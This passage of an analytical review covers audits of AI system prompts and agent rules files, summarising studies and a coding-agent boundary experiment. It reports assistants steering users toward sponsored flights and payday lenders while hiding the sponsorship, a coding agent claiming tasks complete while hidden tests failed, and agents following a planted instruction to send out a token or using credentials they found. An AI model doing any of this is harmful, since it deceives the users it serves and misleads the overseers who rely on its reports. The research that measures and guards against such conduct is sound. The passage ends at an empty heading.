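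Individual agencies can go further, as the Department of Energy does in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Its clause for new AI contracts requires the contractor to provide, if the government asks, "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A summary would be a poor substitute for the full text in an audit, since xAI's description of the May change gave outsiders no wording to test, but a vendor might argue that a summary satisfies the clause.

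The clause also requires advance written notice of some changes, including material changes to safety policies and content-moderation settings that could affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. It doesn't list changes to system prompts among them. A vendor could reasonably treat a line about tone as a matter of style and change it without telling the department, even though such a line was one of the three that xAI blamed in July.

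The department can enforce these obligations by withholding payment or ending a contract if a vendor doesn't correct a violation. But it has so far excluded its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories. Lawfare criticises the federal memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The second criticism is a little too strong, since agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The disclosures go to the agency, so members of the public who use a government chatbot may still not see its instructions.

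### An assistant told to favour sponsored flights

The executive order and the Grok incidents concern political content, but an operator can also use the system prompt to make money at the user's expense. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on an imaginary flight-booking website. The system prompt listed three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial, and included a mild instruction to favour them, such as to "try to guide customers" towards their flights.

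In the first experiment, the user asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai and the model had two similar options. The sponsored flight cost $1,200–1,500, roughly twice as much as the other. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Two other wordings of the instruction did not significantly change the results.

In the second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply concealed the price or failed to disclose the sponsorship. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over the conditions tested. The last two columns include only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

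| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised it when the user had chosen another | Concealed the sponsorship | Concealed the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% | 0% |

Across all the models, replies concealed the sponsorship in 65% of cases and the price in 21%. The system prompts did not tell the models to hide either, so an auditor searching them for an instruction to deceive would have found none. Wu and colleagues point out that omitting the sponsorship could still break US rules on deceptive advertising.

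Grok 4.1 Fast always mentioned the sponsored flight but usually disclosed the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often of the five models, but it almost never explained that an airline it mentioned was a sponsor. A company that chose a model by its recommendation rate alone would miss this difference in disclosure.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The rate at which Claude 4.5 Opus brings up the sponsored flight is 28–50% in the discussion but 56–90%, depending on the condition, in the table. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate of sponsored recommendations to poorer users is 27% in the introduction and 0% in the results. The general pattern doesn't depend on these figures, but the results for individual models may be unreliable.

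### How well the results hold up

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average (range 17% to 81%). This supports the main finding on a mostly different set of models.

The exact rates depend on which model judges the replies. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three LLM judges. GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, gpt-oss-120b classified 65% that way, and GPT-4o-mini 71%. The overall rate of concealing the sponsorship was 33% with GPT-4o as the judge and 34% with GPT-4o-mini, but only 5% with gpt-oss-120b.

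Their first attempt to measure concealment was also flawed. They gave the judge the model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge then counted the sponsorship as disclosed, although the user would never have seen those words, and the concealment rate came out at 3%. An audit of disclosure has to give the judge only the text that reaches the user.

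A tendency to offer expensive flights to people who seem rich could partly explain the results of both experiments. The sponsored flight was always the more expensive one, and the main tests had no condition without the sponsorship instruction. Choosing the sponsors at random rules out a preference for particular airlines, but not this tendency. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of apparently privileged users and 49% of disadvantaged ones. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 the user's wealth, the rate rose from 10–15% at $500 to 88–93% at $200,000, while the size of the website's commission made little difference. Repeating the tests without the sponsorship sentence would show how much the instruction contributes to these recommendations.

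The steering tests are better evidence that the wording of the prompt matters. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials under the original instruction and in 26% when the system prompt also told it to serve only the customer. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often after such additions. Even when the addition told them to consider only the customer, they sometimes recommended it in over 90% of trials. An operator who added a sentence to protect users could therefore unknowingly increase sponsored recommendations.

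### What a traveller could infer

A user of such a website sees only the replies. Most of the newer models stated both prices, so the user could tell that the recommended flight was more expensive, but not why the assistant had recommended it.

Suppose an assistant with no sponsors recommends the more expensive of two similar flights 10% of the time, and one with a sponsorship instruction does so 50% of the time, as GPT-5.1 did. If a user believes that 1 in 20 travel assistants has such an instruction, one expensive recommendation raises the probability that theirs has one to 0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 21%. Three in a row, from independent searches, would raise it to 87%. The 10% is a guess, since the experiments had no condition without sponsors, and a higher figure would weaken the inference considerably.

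General quality tests wouldn't help much. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a chatbot to insert advertisements lowered its scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. A reviewer comparing assistants on ordinary questions could easily attribute a difference that small to chance.

Users can protect themselves without discovering the cause. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message for a neutral table comparing all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. Much of this drop is unsurprising, because the request tells the assistant how to choose. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, worked almost as well and cut the rate to 2% on the open-weight models.

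Such a request works only if the user already suspects a problem and knows what to compare. Wu and colleagues also tested a system prompt instructing the model to promote payday lenders when this would benefit the user. These lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost. When the user described serious money problems, all of the ten models tested except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at least 60% of replies. Someone in that position may not know that cheaper help exists, so they might not ask for it.

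A user who noticed that an assistant kept favouring one airline could not tell whether the operator had instructed it to do so or the model had learned the preference in training. A researcher could swap two flights' prices to see whether the recommendation followed the airline or the price, but this would not show where a preference for the airline came from. The operator could find out by deleting the sentence about sponsors from its instructions and repeating the searches.

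## Comparing a reflection assistant's conversations with its prompt

A traveller on a booking website sees the assistant's replies but not its instructions. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) had both for an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and helped young adults reflect on their careers, so they could compare its behaviour with its system prompt. Because the agent was part of a randomised trial, they could also see how its users fared.

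### Two studies and two prompts

The trial team randomly assigned people to reflect in conversation with the agent or to answer nearly the same questions in an online form. Over four days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. The team ran the trial first with students, then rewrote the prompt and repeated the trial with a national sample recruited online.

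| | Study 1 (May–June 2025) | Study 2 (October–November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in both groups | 165 students | 277 recruited, 224 finished |
| People who talked to the agent | 63 | 122 |
| Agent turns | 2,382 | 6,935 |
| Reply length | Concise | One or two sentences |
| Questions | One at a time | Open-ended, clarifying and "gently challenging" |
| Praise | Only when necessary or appropriate | Not "overly agreeable", no automatic validation |
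| Advice | Offer suggestions and insights | Not mentioned |
| Session length | At least 15 responses from the user | No minimum |

Nepal and colleagues describe no systematic procedure for extracting rules from the prompts. They quote the rules relevant to their analysis and set the two versions of the prompt side by side, so their results don't give a compliance rate for either prompt as a whole. For example, Study 2's prompt also told the agent to be friendly and to convey "understanding and support". They scored neither instruction, and the agent may well have followed both. Their conclusion that the agent followed no rule about how to behave therefore applies only to the rules they measured.

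### How people and models coded the conversations

The researchers defined nine moves that an agent's turn can contain, including open questions, advice, validation (praise, approval or reassurance) and challenge. In a challenge, the agent introduces a doubt or counterpoint that the participant had not raised. Questioning a plan the participant is happy with is a challenge, but asking them to say more about a worry they mentioned is not.

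Two people practised on 40 turns, revised the definitions, and then independently coded 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeded chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of turns on which they agreed and pₑ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Ten of the twelve measures reached at least 0.65, but challenge reached only 0.34. Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, because two coders who never see a challenge agree almost all the time by chance. A second statistic in the paper implies that the coders gave the same answer on about 93 of the 100 turns.

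Language models then labelled all 17,930 turns from the agent and the participants. Nepal and colleagues had tested four models on the turns where both people agreed. For challenge, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.85 and the other three scored 0.20 to 0.39, so they used Sonnet for that label and a cheaper model for most of the others. Sonnet's score must be based on only a few challenges, so one or two different answers would have changed it considerably. This doesn't undermine the finding that challenges were rare. Going by the published agreement figures, even the turns that either person marked as a challenge would make up only about a tenth of the sample.

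### Countable rules and rules of judgement

Anyone can check whether a reply follows a countable rule, such as a length limit, but a rule of judgement describes a manner of replying, so someone has to decide whether a reply fits it.

| Kind | Rule | Study | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable | Reply in one or two sentences | 2 | 72% of replies complied |
| Countable | End with the scripted steps | Both | Did so in 97% and 98% of sessions |
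| Countable | Ask one question at a time | 1 | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of turns |
| Countable | Collect at least 15 responses | 1 | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
| Judgement | Do not overdo positive feedback | 1 | Validated in 84% of turns |
| Judgement | Do not validate automatically | 2 | Validated in 52% of turns |
| Judgement | Ask gently challenging questions | 2 | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |
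| Judgement | Summarise occasionally | 2 | Restated or interpreted the user's words in 84% of turns |

The agent broke the one-question rule in 39% of turns, and few sessions reached the target of 15 responses, so the agent doesn't necessarily follow a rule that is easy to check. Reaching that target also depended on how long participants were willing to talk. Study 2's prompt told the agent to take its topics in order, and compliance with that could also be counted, but the paper reports no rate for it. Compliance with the length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

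Whether the agent broke the rules of judgement depends on how one reads them. An agent that validates in half its turns is not literally validating everything, so Nepal and colleagues tested whether the praise was automatic by comparing how often it followed different kinds of message. The rate stayed between 48% and 57% whether participants were exploring options, describing a difficulty, changing a plan or typing a few words, and rose to 67% when they committed to something. This is fairly good evidence of automatic praise. In the hand-coded sample, about 40% of validations were brief openers such as "Great", so substantive praise appeared in roughly a third of turns.

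The prompt also didn't specify how many challenges would be enough. The assistant challenged participants in 1.2% of Study 2's turns, or about 83 times in 457 sessions. Even if one challenge per session would have satisfied the rule, more than four-fifths of the sessions had none, and 55% of participants never received one.

### The same rate with and without the instruction

The agent challenged participants in 1.1% of turns in Study 1, where the prompt had no instruction to do so, and in 1.2% of turns in Study 2, where the prompt included a direct instruction to do so.

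This is stronger evidence than the 1.2% alone, which might only reflect a strict definition of challenge. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of real challenges and wrongly labels a share f of other turns. If the true rate of challenge is p, the measured rate is sp + f(1 − p). With a true rate of p₁ under the instruction and p₀ without it, the difference between the measured rates is

(s − f)(p₁ − p₀).

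If a judge recognised only a third of challenges and had no false positives, a true rise from 3% to 30% would appear as a rise from 1% to 10%. Both figures would be too low, but the effect of the instruction would still be obvious.

The comparison can also show when a high compliance rate is misleading. Study 2's prompt told the agent to ask open-ended questions, and 79% of its turns contained one. But the rate was 78% in Study 1, where the core instructions that the paper reproduces from the prompt don't include this request. The agent would probably have asked open-ended questions in Study 2 without the instruction.

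Chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect on how often the assistant challenged participants. Based on the rounded rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.4 to +0.6 percentage points, or somewhat wider because turns from the same participant resemble each other. However, the trial team rewrote the whole prompt and recruited different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. Shorter replies may have left less room for counterpoints in Study 2, and the invitation to offer insights may have prompted a few counterpoints in Study 1. The researchers also validated Sonnet only on Study 2, so its accuracy could differ on Study 1. Deleting only the words "gently challenging" and regenerating replies to the same messages would isolate their effect.

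Other behaviours did change with the prompt. The share of replies no longer than two sentences rose from 24% to 72%, and advice fell from 20% of turns to 8% when the prompt stopped asking for it. Validation fell from 84% to 52%. Nepal and colleagues state in their discussion that no rule about manner changed the agent's behaviour, but the drop in validation may be an exception. Either the firmer wording or the shorter replies could have caused it.

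### A scripted behaviour linked to doubt

In Study 2, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful, than people who filled in the form. To look for a cause, the researchers tested whether eight features of the conversations were associated with four outcomes for 107 participants, adjusting for age, gender and starting score. One of the 32 associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The more often the agent asked participants to decide, the more doubt they reported afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in these requests was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt.

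The agent was following its script when it made these demands, because each activity directed it to get the participant to settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy or a set of steps. In one exchange, which the paper paraphrases, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying broadly would work better. The participant chose to combine them. The agent praised the answer, then asked which one the participant would realistically try first.

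The form asked for the same decisions but accepted whatever participants wrote. When participants declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, and those commitments were worded less firmly than the others (3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with about 4.3).

The agent's constant praise broke its instructions but had no detectable link to any outcome. An audit that scored only compliance would have counted the praise as a failure and the demands to decide as a success, although only the demands were associated with harm.

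That association may not be causal. Indecisive people attract more demands and may end up more doubtful whatever the agent does. Adjusting for their initial doubt may not fully remove this bias. If pressure were the cause, repeated demands should matter most, but their association with doubt was weaker and not statistically significant. The link between demands and doubt was also weaker and not significant in Study 1. Two further predictions the researchers wrote down in advance, about open career options and conflicting advice, failed. A trial that randomly varied how often the agent asked for a decision would be a much better test.

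### Whether judges agree on what a rule requires

An agent can score low on a vague rule because the wording allows several readings, the agent fails to comply, or the judge misapplies the rule. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about the wording. The researchers had language models write more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a user's demand for a punchy business claim and the need for accuracy. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value. The spread of the scores showed where the twelve models diverged.

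The researchers then gave three judges OpenAI's full *Model Spec* and asked whether responses from five OpenAI models complied. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%. Pairs of judges agreed 68–77% of the time. Claude and o3 agreed least. If they had flagged responses at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 51% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among all three judges beyond what chance would produce, was 0.42.

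The rule for combining the judges' verdicts changed the results considerably. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models diverged most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to flag each response, and in 49.4% if one judge's flag was enough.

Claude was the stricter judge in some cases and o3 in others. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. o3 considered it compliant because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. In a case about loan decisions, Claude accepted the response, but o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements themselves and attribute most of them to different readings of the text. They had deliberately generated difficult trade-offs, so agreement on everyday requests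 is probably higher.

Judge models can also disagree about how to apply a single rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude. For 20 of the rules, five judge models were not unanimous in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they split in over 85% of scenarios. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since five independent judges who each departed from the usual answer 13% of the time would also split in about half of all cases.

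Comparing model judges with people helps show whether the judge is at fault. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that, when rating the accuracy of answers, the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (kappas of 0.78–0.82, compared with 0.80 between people). *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had the same judges and people rate the same answers in several ways. Models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with one another on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective ratings.

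Subjective questions don't always cause this gap. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gave the judge a detailed rubric for undesirable behaviour, and the judge's kappa with people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. But matching human agreement is a low standard when people barely agree. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), human agreement on naturalness, fluency and coherence was close to zero, though the test used only 12 dialogues.

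An auditor can separate the three causes by writing example responses and having people label them before scoring the agent. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. When the automated grader's verdict differs from the human label, a reviewer decides whether the rubric, the grader or the label is wrong. Once people and the grader agree on the examples, a low score is much better evidence against the agent. GPT-4o complied in 72% of these tests and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, so a newer model might also follow the reflection agent's prompt more closely.

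### Replacing a vague rule with a checkable one

Nepal and colleagues recommend rewriting vague rules so that a developer can check them from transcripts. They suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and none in a turn that asks for a decision. To get the agent to challenge the user, they suggest having a second model produce one counterpoint per session and logging whether the agent delivered it. They did not test these rewrites.

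He et al. tested whether rewriting rules makes verdicts more consistent. They prompted one judge model to read each rule in 12 ways, for example narrowly or according to its purpose, and measured how much its verdicts disagreed, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing it to "must not promote or condone" them reduced average disagreement from 0.265 to 0.027.

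The new wording is easier to apply partly because it requires less. A recipe that never mentions torture satisfies the new version but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

The suggested limit on praise has a similar weakness. An agent could comply by putting one affirming clause in every turn that didn't ask for a decision, yet it would praise people more often than the original agent did. Likewise, a trivial counterpoint would satisfy a quota of one per session, even if it came while someone was describing a bad day.

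Splitting a judgement into parts also leaves open how to weigh them. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the majority verdicts of people and language models matched on 54 of 55 comparisons of separate attributes, but on only 13 of 22 overall verdicts. Judges can disagree about the parts too. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges applied itemised criteria to the same research reports, and their agreement had kappas of only about 0.48 to 0.57.

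A developer can avoid some of these problems by leaving the rule of judgement in the prompt and using the count only in the audit. The agent then has no quota to satisfy mechanically, and a reviewer can read some of the counted turns to see whether they contain real challenges. If the trial team had counted challenges after Study 1, they would have known that the agent almost never challenged anyone and, before starting Study 2, could have tested whether the new wording changed this.

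## Giving one rules file to four coding agents

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave the same rules file to four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. OpenCode is open source and ran on a DeepSeek model. The file contained 278 words of instructions for a Python web application, such as storing money as decimals and never logging passwords. Dhuri wanted to know whether the file improved the agents' code and whether it kept them from crossing security boundaries.

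For the first part, Dhuri built 20 small applications, each with a three-step task and tests that the agents could not read. The agents did each task with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. The neutral file helps separate the effect of the rules from that of extra text. Claude Code worked on all 20 applications and the other agents on 12 or 13, giving 168 usable three-step runs.

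Dhuri registered nine hypotheses and deposited the code for judging them before the counted runs began.

| Prediction about the rules file | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fewer bugs than with no file | Inconclusive |
| Fewer bugs than with the neutral file | Not evaluated, because it depended on the first |
| The rules fade, so agents break them more by the third step | Inconclusive |
| The share of hidden tests passed falls by no more than 5 points | Inconclusive |
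| The file raises costs, but its rules add little beyond its length | Second half supported for Claude Code; no verdict for the others |
| Fewer crossings at each of four boundaries (four hypotheses) | No verdict |

The bug comparison failed because there were no bugs to prevent. Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code. Dhuri read each one without knowing which file the agent had received and found that all 31 were false alarms.

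### One rule that Codex read differently

The hidden tests revealed a defect in the rules file. The table shows the average share of these tests that each agent passed at the end of a task.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5) | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini Flash models) | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
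| OpenCode (DeepSeek) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's drop came from a rule about repeated requests. If a customer's browser sends the same payment twice, the server should charge the customer only once. To ensure this, senders often attach an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the server recognise a repeat. The rules file required such a key for "any handler that can be retried (webhooks, payment calls)". It also required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified.

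The words in brackets could be the full list or two examples. Codex treated them as examples and required a key on other routes too, such as one that issues access credentials. The hidden tests never send a key, so the application rejected their requests. The other three agents read the rule more narrowly.

Codex's reading is defensible because another line in the file required agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. But that line also required them to stay consistent with the task and not invent scope, which supports the other reading. Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the tasks, did not notice the clash beforehand. A developer who tested the file only with Claude Code would probably have missed it too.

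Codex's own reports would not have revealed the problem. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported the task complete while more than half of the hidden tests failed. It also said, correctly, that its own tests passed, but it had written them to match its reading of the rule. The 11 steps come from only four applications, since a mistake in the first step carried over into later ones. Each agent also did each task only once under each condition, so Codex might have read the rule differently on another run.

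### Attempts to cross four boundaries

For the second part, Dhuri built four situations in which an agent could finish its work by doing something it shouldn't:

- Refused endpoint: the approved service refuses a request, and the documentation mentions an old route marked "do not use".
- Destructive shortcut: the agent's access token doesn't work, but a more powerful one is in an unrelated file, and a destructive administrative command is available.
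- Planted instruction: material that the agent has to read tells it to send its token to another address.
- Planted package: a project file recommends an invented outside package for a job that Python's standard library can do.

For each situation, Dhuri added one relevant rule to the rules file. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode each worked on five applications per situation under all three conditions, for a total of 180 runs. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts that users normally see before approving risky actions, so the results don't show what a user with the prompts on would experience.

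Dhuri checked the service's request log or, for the package, ran an automatic search of the finished code to determine whether an agent had crossed a boundary, and disregarded the agent's own account. In some runs, a separate filter, which Dhuri calls a gate, compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones before it reached the service. The gate blocked any match and logged the attempt.

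A mistake in the run script spoiled the main comparison. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but at the three boundaries that involved the service, the script ran them only with it. The neutral-file runs had no gate. Because agents could not succeed in crossing those boundaries in the gated runs, the study can only count attempts, which are runs in which the agent sent a forbidden request or added the package, whether or not it succeeded. Each cell in the table is out of 15 runs, and the last three columns combine all three conditions.

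| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused endpoint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Destructive shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Planted package | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of these 13 runs, only four were crossings by the registered definition, and all four had the neutral file. The gate stopped five, the service refused three, and one agent contacted the forbidden address without sending its token. OpenCode accounts for 11 of the 13, but the design can't show whether the cause was the DeepSeek model or the software around it. OpenCode pointed out the planted instruction in 13 of its 15 runs, more often than either of the others, but still followed it at least partly in five.

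We can learn almost nothing from the difference between three attempts without the rules file and two with it. If crossing attempts occur in 7% of runs without a file, detecting a drop to half that rate would take about 630 runs per condition. Dhuri had 45 with the gate, or 60 including the package runs. The registered plan required at least 20 runs per condition at each boundary before any verdict.

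One result does suggest that the file influenced OpenCode. Without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found in the project in all five destructive-shortcut runs. With the file, which included a rule against using credentials not given for the task, it tried to in one of five runs, and the gate blocked it. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time, but Dhuri picked this result out of many secondary measures, so it needs repeating.

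Dhuri did not carry out several other parts of the plan. Dhuri never tested Gemini CLI on the boundaries because the prepaid credit ran out. Dhuri also dropped tests of a file the agent wrote itself, a file with an outdated rule, and repeating the rules at every step. No second person was available to score the agents' messages.

Dhuri concludes that a rules file is advice and a gate is a control. Agents made blocked attempts even with the file present, which supports calling it advice only in the narrow sense that it doesn't guarantee compliance. The Agentic AI Foundation also regards AGENTS.md as advice, as Anthropic does CLAUDE.md. But Dhuri's data don't show how much the advice reduces crossings. The gate's perfect record follows from its design, because it blocks whatever is on its list and nothing else.

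### Four features of a rules file

A developer whose agent ignores a rule may try shortening the file or moving the rule to the top. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested such changes in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The rule was to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked each function for it. Without a rules file, the models never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions, so any comments that appeared with one were due to the rule. McMillan then varied four features of the instructions, with 50 sessions in each condition.

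| Feature | Levels tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three-quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Compliance varied much more between the five coding tasks, from 45% for reorganising a sidebar to 84% for writing a button, and also varied between sessions on the same task, so a gap of a few points between two file layouts could easily be chance.

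The contradictory rule prohibited ordinary comments inside functions, so no function could satisfy both rules. I'm a little surprised that the contradiction had no effect, since clashing skills of equal rank caused large drops in Razmara and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps the agent treated the specific requirement as an exception to the general style rule, as Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team would have done. A contradictory rule that named `// @tracked` might have had more effect.

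### What the null results can exclude

Failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For the contradictory rule, the observed difference was 0.3 percentage points, plus or minus about 4 points. An effect of 15 points is therefore very unlikely, but a loss of 3 points remains possible.

McMillan states that the data rule out effects larger than about 6 points from the rule's position or the number of files. This seems too strong, because 6 points is the margin of error on either side of the observed difference. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the bottom than at the top, so the interval runs from roughly no difference to a loss of 12 points. The same applies to using four files instead of one. The margin also matches a calculation that treats every function as independent, but functions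 from the same session probably resemble one another, which would make the true interval wider.

The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction. McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction, and still favoured it under different assumptions about how large an effect might be. The length analysis appears to test for a steady rise or fall, so it is weaker evidence against a pattern that rises and then drops. Still, the shortest file had the lowest compliance, so these results give a developer no reason to cut a 500-line file to 25 lines.

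These limits apply only to the range McMillan tested. Agents might respond differently to a file of 5,000 lines, or to a rule that takes more thought than inserting a comment.

McMillan found a larger effect when examining the data afterwards. Each additional function the agent wrote in a session was associated with 5.6% lower odds of including the comment. If compliance started at 80%, ten more functions at that rate would bring it to about 69%. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall trend. Among sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. A test that asked for a single function would therefore overstate compliance in longer work. Even in sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, it left the comment out of 28% of functions.

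### Turning a rule into a check

McMillan's program could find every missing comment, but it ran only after the session ended. A developer could instead run such checks while the agent works and return the errors to it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that creates these checks from an existing rules file.

One of Sharma's examples comes from the instructions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The project compiles its code continuously in the background, and agents are supposed to read the output of that process. The file therefore says: "NEVER use `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files". ContextCov handles the rule as follows:

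1. It reads the file as a tree of headings and extracts the rule together with the heading above it, "Validating TypeScript changes". The headings can define a rule's scope. For example, "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't apply to the rest of the project.
2. A language model rewrites the rule so that it makes sense on its own: "Block npm run compile commands".
3. A language model classifies it as a rule about commands. The other classes are rules about source code, rules about how parts of the project may depend on one another, and design principles that require judgement.
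4. A coding agent writes a short Python function for the rule. Here it needs to reject a command if the program is `npm` and its arguments are `run compile`.
5. ContextCov tests that the function runs, then saves it with the original wording so that a developer can review or edit it.
6. When the agent types an `npm` command, the computer runs a small wrapper program first. The wrapper applies the check. If the command is forbidden, the wrapper stops it and shows the agent the rule. Otherwise it passes the command to the real `npm`.

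The check runs outside the model, so the agent can't overlook it even after writing twenty functions. ContextCov analyses the structure of each file to check rules about source code. It checks rules about dependencies by mapping which parts of the project import which others.

The example also shows how a check can differ from its rule. The original rule prohibited the command only for compiling TypeScript, but the rewritten version prohibits it altogether, which would block legitimate work if the command has other uses. The check can also be too narrow, because an agent could start the same compilation with another command.

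### How much the checks improved compliance

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 software repair tasks from 12 Python projects. In one condition, the agent had the rules in its prompt. In the other two, it also received up to five rounds of feedback, either from ContextCov's checks or from a second language model that reviewed its work. The table shows how many final solutions violated none of the rules and how many fixed the problem.

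| Condition | No violations | Problem fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Review by a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but the same checks both guided the agent and scored its final work. An agent that receives error messages from the checks will score better on them, even where the checks are wrong. Human reviewers examined 384 of the violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and found that 83% were real, so some of the improvement may come from satisfying mistaken checks. A fairer test would have people judge the final solutions against the original wording, without knowing which condition produced them.

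The figure for the second model is less certain. Sharma reports the same result for its solutions whether ContextCov's checks or the reviewing model marked them, with 151 of 300 free of violations and 1.01 violations on average. This could be a coincidence, but one set of numbers may have replaced the other by mistake.

The rules may also have been unusually easy to check. The projects had no suitable rules files for these older tasks, so Sharma had a language model write them from contributor guides, automated test settings and the configuration of existing code checkers. A program can already enforce the rules taken from a code checker's configuration. Real rules files probably contain more advice that no program can check.

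The checks did not seem to hinder the repairs. The agent fixed 13 more problems with the checks than with the prompt alone (p = 0.031), although Sharma did not adjust for making three such comparisons.

### Rules that a program cannot check reliably

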